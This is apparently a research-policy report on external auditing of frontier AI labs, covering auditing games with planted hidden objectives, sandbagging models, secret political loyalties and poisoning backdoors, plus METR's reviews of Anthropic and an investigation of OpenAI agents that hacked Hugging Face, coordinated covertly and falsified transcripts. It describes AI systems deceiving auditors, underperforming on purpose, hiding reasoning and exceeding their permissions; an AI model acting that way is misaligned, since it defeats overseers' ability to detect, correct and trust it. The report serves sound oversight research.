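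Apollo Research proposes three kinds of assessment. In one, a checkpoint evaluation, the lab could run a fixed set of the auditors' tests on its checkpoints, but the auditors would learn more if they could query the checkpoints directly and follow up on what they found.

In a data inspection, auditors look at the examples and tasks the model trained on, and at records of its attempts. This could show whether the lab had been rewarding the model for scheming during training. It could also help identify the cause of any scheming, which matters because one bad dataset would be easier to fix than an incentive present across hundreds of tasks.

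In a process review, the lab gives auditors a record of what went wrong during training and how it responded. Suppose staff see alarming reasoning and train the model on nicer-looking examples until its reasoning looks better. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may learn to hide the alarming reasoning. Auditors who saw only the final model, or even all the training data, could miss this.

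These assessments could run alongside training, so they wouldn't need to delay a release. Secrecy is the harder problem. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a lab can protect it by limiting how much leaves its computers, but a training method may fit in a single sentence that an auditor would remember. Apollo Research nevertheless considers secrecy easier to protect in process reviews than in data inspections, because a lab could share a redacted log.

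The case for this is still speculative. Apollo Research plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea, and it admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a model develop this kind of scheming outside an experiment, so nobody knows how to test for it reliably. Auditors need access to develop good methods, but labs have little reason to let them in until they have some. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old training run, because a leak would harm the lab much less.

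## Does deeper access find more?

Proponents of deeper access assume that auditors who see more will find more. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to help evaluators miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms. Researchers have tested this assumption with auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and see who can find it. So far, training data and fine-tuning have helped auditors more in these games than most tools for reading a model's activations.

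### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit invented flaws in its reward model, the software that scores answers during training, and then to hide that it was doing so. For example, the reward model supposedly gave higher scores to answers that recommended films or put chocolate in recipes, so the trained model did these things even where they made no sense. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

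*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed.

One successful approach used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a list of activations *h* as a sum of a few directions from a long catalogue: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where most of the *f* values are zero. Each direction, or feature, tends to be active on particular subjects, so an auditor can look for suspicious ones. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) recounts that asking the model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

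Black-box testing could still reveal hints of the objective. One method was to have the model continue a text about an assistant that behaved strangely, and 11.4% of the continuations contained a hint. At that rate, 20 tries would produce at least one hint 91% of the time. But the auditor has to think of this method, have an interface that allows it, and recognise the hint.

The game can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the winners had both. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replayed the game, and both interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42% with no change in access. These rates may be inflated, because Anthropic had used the game to develop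 the agents.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it harder not to confess, and the black-box tricks then almost never worked. A sparse autoencoder did reveal a feature that was active when the model exploited a flaw. But the feature also responds to chemistry terms, and the researchers, who knew what they were looking for, were unsure whether finding it would have helped a team that didn't.

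### Models that pretend to be weaker

A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Britain's AI Security Institute ran to see whether auditors could detect this. A red team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

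In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes on activations. It could not fine-tune the models or use gradients. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. The table shows how likely the team thought it was, at the end of each phase, that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
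|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that it was confident only Cedar should be deployed.

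Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to copy a real, weaker model, including that model's token probabilities, so its mistakes looked natural. In an easier practice game, the red team made two sandbaggers by instructing a model to do badly. Reading transcripts caught one of them and raised no false alarms.

The probes did point to Cedar, which scored high for deception on many tasks and more consistently than any other model. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the team couldn't cleanly separate real signals from false ones, so it mostly relied on prompting instead. Prompting misled the team because harmless models often improved as much as sandbagging ones.

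Fine-tuning worked better. When the team trained Cedar on one correct worked answer to a task and then retested it, its scores jumped. The method also gave false alarms, since the harmless Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a science test. The team did not have time to try fine-tuning on the hacking challenges. When researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. They believe this would have been enough to expose Oak, so a few more days might have helped the team as much as another level of access.

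In the final game, training on a correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, whether or not it proved that they had been hiding anything. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can therefore measure its ability after fine-tuning without establishing whether it was sandbagging. This requires at least one correct answer to train on, which may be hard to get for tasks that few people can do. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a planted trigger may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

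How well audits worked depended largely on whether the model concealed its behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit methods on models that sabotaged the company but had not been trained to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

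### When asking well beats looking inside

Games with human teams are too small to compare many tools, and nobody can play the same game twice. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, to test 56 models in AuditBench. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It ended each audit with up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

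| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion (the model continues raw text) | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling (the model writes the user's next message) | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the model's reply) | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated black-box auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

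The three best tools were black-box, meaning they don't require access to the model's internals. All three used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and without those prompts the same techniques did no better than plain chat. The tools do require control over the format of a conversation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. A lab could make a black-box audit considerably stronger by giving auditors that control.

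White-box tools helped only on the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

In one case, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. The auditor found it in one of 16 attempts with plain chat, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance. Activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised this to 14, but two automated black-box tools each raised it to 15.

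Some tools also hindered the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false confessions. It also neglected useful tools. When text completion was available but not automated, the auditor didn't call it at all in two-thirds of its attempts. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools, so the results reflect a small AI model's investigative skill as much as what activations contain.

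### Which internals carry the signal

An auditor may not need a white-box tool if it can ask the model why it did something. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when asking is enough. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden rules. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned a false explanation, and some learned none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows how often it was right.

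| What the auditor saw | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and the best gradient-based tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Asking the model questions worked best when it answered truthfully, but made the audit worse when it didn't. The gradient-based tool worked nearly as well in every case, so it is useful to an auditor who can't tell whether to believe the model. Sparse autoencoders and two other families of white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

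Zhong and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Suppose a model decides whether to buy a car from its price alone. Its activations still contain the colour, because the colour is in the prompt. A tool that lists what the activations contain will therefore report both. A gradient will be large only for the price, because changing the colour would not affect the decision. The models in the study were small and followed simple rules, so real audits are probably harder.

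### What the training data gave away

Lamerton and Roger trained models to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved normally, and they refused similar requests that would have benefited someone else.

Five black-box techniques never detected the models' loyalty to a politician when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, asking directly worked in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. An auditor looking for an unknown loyalty would have to guess who might benefit from it.

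It was much easier to detect from the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. At about 3%, a sample of 100 conversations would include at least one planted example about 96% of the time.

A careful attacker could use far fewer poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that around 250 are enough to plant a backdoor during a model's initial training. If 250 were hidden among ten million documents, a random sample of 100 would include at least one about 0.25% of the time, so the auditor would need to scan the whole dataset. The experiment did not test white-box tools on the loyal models, so it doesn't show that training data is better than activations for this purpose.

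### An exchange rate between access, data and computing power

In the study they published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for poor access with more queries or more computing power. Their method has four steps:

1. choose something to audit, and a score for how well the audit does,
2. train a small neural network to do the audit from whatever the auditor may see,
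3. repeat this for many combinations of access, number of queries and size of the auditor's network,
4. draw lines connecting combinations that score the same, like the contour lines on a map.

If a line connects a combination of little access and many queries to one of more access and fewer queries, the auditor can make up for limited access with more queries. If the line runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't reduce the number of queries the auditor needs.

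They applied this to three tasks. In the first, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Better access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was fairly large. This makes sense because unequal treatment is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs. In the simplest such estimate, random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so going from 4 queries to 100 cuts it to a fifth.

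In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. The auditor's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen fake answer as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many queries it made, because a "yes" to one question looks the same as a "yes" to another. Seeing the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. The layer of activations nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

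The third task was to detect lies by four large open language models, using the same kind of score. Access to one layer of activations, the one nearest the output, raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and that one layer, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. It scored 0.98 with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts.

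On these numbers, a lab could give an auditor most of the benefit of white-box access by sharing one layer. But the lies were all of one kind, which the models had been instructed to tell. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same detectors on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, the score was close to chance and more access lowered it, probably because the detector had learned details specific to the lies it was trained on. An auditor looking for deception in a new model usually won't have labelled examples of the relevant kind of lie.

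The study's main result is that no single level of access suits every audit. It recommends that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. The three tasks are only examples, and two of them used very small models, so the specific exchange rates shouldn't go into a regulation.

### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, can undermine an audit whose tests are otherwise good. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that auditors need white-box access because those who can only read what a model writes can't rule out awareness that the model never mentions. Apollo concluded that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box test.

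There is fairly good evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o3 took more covert actions when researchers deleted its reasoning about being in a test. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate of covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. But the researchers edited only the model's written reasoning, so the experiment supports giving auditors the raw chain of thought and control over it, neither of which requires access to activations.

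The case for white-box access depends more on awareness of being tested that models don't write down. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic's tools for translating activations into text have since shown signs of this awareness 16% of the time in a model that never mentioned it. For Mythos Preview, white-box methods suggested awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings.

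When Anthropic used steering to suppress this awareness in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions. Steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, the behaviours that most worry Apollo Research. According to the same summary, the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Steering therefore showed that ordinary tests had understated the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but it did not reveal hidden scheming. The result may not hold for other models. In the later Opus 4.7, suppressing awareness increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

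It is also unclear how far to trust a steered model. Steering can damage a model's judgement as well as remove its suspicion, and either could make it more willing to help with misuse. The false confessions in AuditBench came from a different kind of steering, but they show that an intervention can create the problem it is supposed to reveal. An auditor would want to compare the result with that of steering the model equally strongly in an unrelated direction.

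Apollo Research's most modest request is that outside evaluators get whatever kind of access a lab's own tests relied on, unless the lab can show that they don't need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from better access, but the request is reasonable. If Anthropic needed steering to interpret its own results, an outsider checking those results needs it too.

### Which questions each kind of access has answered

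| Question | Access that has answered it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model do something visible, or treat groups differently? | Black-box, with enough queries | Rare triggers and awareness of tests |
| What could the model do if it were holding back? | Fine-tuning, with a correct example | Can't reliably show that it was holding back |
| Did someone plant a secret loyalty? | Training data | A few examples in a huge dataset |
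| Is this reply a lie of a known kind? | One layer of activations | Much less reliable on new kinds of lie |
| What drives a decision if the model's explanation may be false? | Gradients | Tested on small models with simple rules |
| Does the model have an unknown hidden goal? | Weights and training data together in one game, automated black-box prompts in AuditBench | Depends heavily on how well the model conceals it |
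| Would the model behave worse if it didn't suspect a test? | Editing its reasoning, or steering | Steering may itself cause the change |

Nearly all this evidence comes from tests on faults that researchers planted, so that they could check the auditors' findings against a known answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the fault into the model, and that a tool's success may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. This could bias comparisons between tools in either direction. Planted faults may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they are. But researchers also train these models to resist questioning, which makes black-box methods look worse than they might on models without that training.

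## How have outside auditors been let in so far?

The first outside tests of leading models were narrow, and the testers could say little about them. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, under nondisclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes this early work as informal pilots, not audits. METR had warned that nobody could reliably judge GPT-4's dangerous abilities until testers had worked with the final version and fine-tuned the model themselves. METR then seems to have had no special access for some time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an AI Lab Watch blog post written to correct the impression that METR routinely saw models early.

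Since late 2025 METR has seen far more, mostly at Anthropic. METR also publishes unusually detailed accounts of its access, which is why most of the table below is about it. Other auditors may have had access that nobody has described.

| Engagement | Time | What METR saw | Contact with staff | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, Anthropic, 2025 | About ten weeks | Unredacted drafts, the internal review, samples of test data | Written answers, calls, one structured interview | Could not verify figures on computing power |
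| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic, early 2026 | About four weeks | Unredacted report, draft of the internal review | Answers to more than two dozen questions | Some key answers do not appear in Anthropic's report |
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies, early 2026 | One month | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, facts about internal use | Information from each company | Four companies to cover at once |
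| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Nine researchers | Could not query the main model |
| Pace of AI research, Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Eleven weeks | Unreleased models' scores, computing power, headcount, use of AI | About fifteen interviews | The public can't see most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team, Anthropic, from October 2026 | Ongoing | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk teams see them | Everyday contact | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |

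### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its pilot sabotage report on 20 August 2025, and METR published its review on 28 October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in an appendix how the two organisations worked together. A small METR team discussed the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Besides the report and the internal review, the team saw raw samples from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence the company had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. METR also got permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint of the model.

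METR couldn't inspect everything, so it listed ten assumptions that its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. These concerned, for example, whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities, whether staff had ever seen it underperform on purpose, and whether the chain of thought that METR could read was the original or a software summary. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The answers remain confidential.

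Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's main remaining disagreement came from the same issue. It thought Opus 4 could in theory act on misaligned goals by something like instinct, without any reasoning that a monitor could read, though it considered this unlikely.

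METR also wanted to check the answers against what employees believed. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one employee, who said nothing substantially at odds with the company's answers. One interview is weak evidence. If one employee in ten knew of a contradiction and would mention it, a single interview would have a 10% chance of revealing it, while fifteen would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15).

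METR had to accept some evidence it could not directly verify, including Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. Still, the exchange improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine, in part because Anthropic dealt with many of the complaints. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. Ten months later, staff gathering transcripts for METR came across the fourth of Anthropic's hacking incidents.

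The next round was quicker. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews on 12 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, marks the places where Anthropic's private answers changed its opinion. They did so in both directions:

- METR dropped one objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research.
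- It downgraded another after learning more about a scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but people had looked these over and found nothing more worrying than in the rest.
- Anthropic disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could complete a hidden side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught.
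- Details of how training had changed since Opus 4.5 made METR less willing to treat the older model's good behaviour as reassurance about the newer one.

Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have learned none of this. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was uncertain about one of the main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

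In May METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, but METR (2026) did not think the section adequately supported this. METR noted in its updated review that the section relied on a survey of 16 employees, and thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't replace a researcher, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would disagree is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so increase the danger, well before fully automating it.

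METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the section's evidence. It agreed because, since Opus 4.6 came out, METR's own tests had shown the model's limits and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a field. In March, too, METR had been more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a model used only inside the company would have no such record, so the quality of the company's own evidence would matter much more.

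### Four companies in one month

All these reviews started from a document Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead chose its own question. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether AI agents inside each company could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission.

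Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including its raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used AI, how the company monitored it, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be disclosed, and then wrote the public version. Companies could leave partway through without METR disclosing that they had.

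METR grouped the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could carry out), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

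Because METR reviewed companies rather than particular releases, it could examine models before anyone had announced them, or models that no customer would ever use. But it examined them in less depth, because it had to cover four companies between 16 February and 16 March. That is about 20 working days, which Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum for one company's model. METR's evidence was also uneven. For Anthropic, it could draw on David Rein's three weeks of attacks on the company's internal monitoring, which an Anthropic employee had arranged separately. METR had no equivalent exercise at the other three companies, so it relied more on their own descriptions of their monitoring.

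### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the reverse, with one company, one incident and very detailed records. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they had agreed to answer:

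1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to the bad behaviour?

OpenAI added the last question, which is fair because the people who made the test estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks had a reason to look for ways to cheat. But the agreement left out three questions that METR had recommended for investigations of this kind: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answering these would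 be more useful for judging future danger than knowing the sequence of events in July.

OpenAI also limited the scope to events from 26 June to 13 July. The company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repairs were out of scope.

The investigators were due to spend two days on the premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days on 5 August and another two on 15 August.

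| | First two visits | Third visit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300 in total |
| How OpenAI selected them | A search for signs of the break-in | A search for any use of the main message board |
| Limit on querying OpenAI's model | 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million | 400 million tokens a minute |

The change in how OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as the number. A search for signs of a break-in mostly finds agents that took part in one, so it doesn't reliably show how many didn't. In the final report, METR estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them, or 58%, joined the attack. The first search would tend to miss agents like the other 500.

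The larger set also let the investigators test whether they were missing anything. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. From this they concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

The extra data let the investigators correct at least one misunderstanding. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the others' work. While active, this agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Whether the agents had followed a plan or a leader is directly relevant to the sixth question, and a report written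 after two days would probably have got it wrong.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how OpenAI had compiled the datasets. They could not search the company's systems themselves but could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

The investigators could not query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using it too. The investigators could only read what the model had already written, so they could not do the kind of rerun that led Anthropic to correct its first account of the Mythos 5 incident.

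Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 31 working days to finish a transcript of five million tokens, assuming three words for every four tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that people didn't notice for some time and sometimes described deceptive behaviour too charitably.

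GPT-5.6 Sol did this reading, and it was also the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the attackers. METR could not rule out that it had misled them, although they never caught it lying. An auditor might prefer another company's model, but that would mean sending OpenAI's raw chains of thought to a competitor. An open model running on OpenAI's computers might be a reasonable compromise.

The agents under investigation could also tamper with the evidence. METR estimated that agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. Agents had gained control of the system holding the message board before OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

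The three investigators deserve a good deal of confidence on what the agents did and wrote, and much less on why.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal figures

While that investigation was under way, METR began a longer one at Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. This comes to roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 on the premises at OpenAI.

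METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount and how staff used AI. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

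Access to internal data changed the estimate. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 by a similar measure and attributed the difference to its use of scores from models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider limited to public models would have unknowingly relied on outdated information.

Access to the company also helped METR decide which evidence to discount. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight because employees had answered without much thought and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. It had criticised a staff survey in May for similar reasons, but this time it had other data to compare with the polls.

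METR changed its view of what might slow progress over the next year several times during the eleven weeks, and it still had little confidence in its answer. If it had left after two weeks, it might have published a quite different answer with at least as much confidence.

METR used the same access to review the automated-research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had objected to Anthropic's argument in May, and in this review it also doubted a specific judgement.

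Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also pointed out that the assessment was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and had begun well before it.

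### Access at other labs and for governments

OpenAI has given outsiders access for more than the July incident. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research finished three weeks of testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misaligned behaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. Rein's exercise at Anthropic in the spring also lasted three weeks. METR's *Updates* also lists tests before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

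OpenAI has said that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research fits these recommendations. It also shows how much depends on that initial agreement, because once the two sides had settled on the seven questions, more data could only improve the answers to those questions.

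Google DeepMind and Meta have opened up less to outside auditors, judging by METR's record. Both took part in the month-long exercise in early 2026, and METR names them, along with Amazon, among the companies that have helped it pilot risk assessments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, isn't on that list, though it has given METR model access and free tokens. An evaluator can use tokens to run more tests, but can't learn from them how the company trained a model or what its staff have seen the model do.

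Government institutes also depend on the labs' goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The institute has no legal power to insist on testing a model, so its access was no more secure than a nonprofit's. Within days of declining, Anthropic promised private evaluators much deeper access than the institute had been given to Opus 4.6.

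### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon agreed. Anthropic announced its first such team on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. There are exceptions for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

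In its earlier work, METR had to request documents and send questions, so it had to know what to ask for. Someone who works in a lab's office and can log in to its systems can come across an important file by accident or hear a colleague complain about a problem.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access, which Reuters described:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| One | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
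| Two | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Three | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier two |

Publication rights therefore expand most between the first and second tiers, while access expands most between the second and third. An evaluator in tier two could state its views more freely than one in tier one, but Anthropic would still choose much of what the evaluator saw.

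METR is in the top tier, but it is less clear where SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, belongs. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic's post originally put SecureBio in tier one, but the company later deleted this and Reuters corrected its story, as Soni explained in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights to publish once the review is finished. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company during the review that decides its future access.

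The position of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is also unsettled. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty would lead its first embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe models during training and speak directly to staff. Faculty's planned work includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. A month later, though, Anthropic said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and rights to publish, so Faculty was not the first evaluator to be embedded, despite being the first named.

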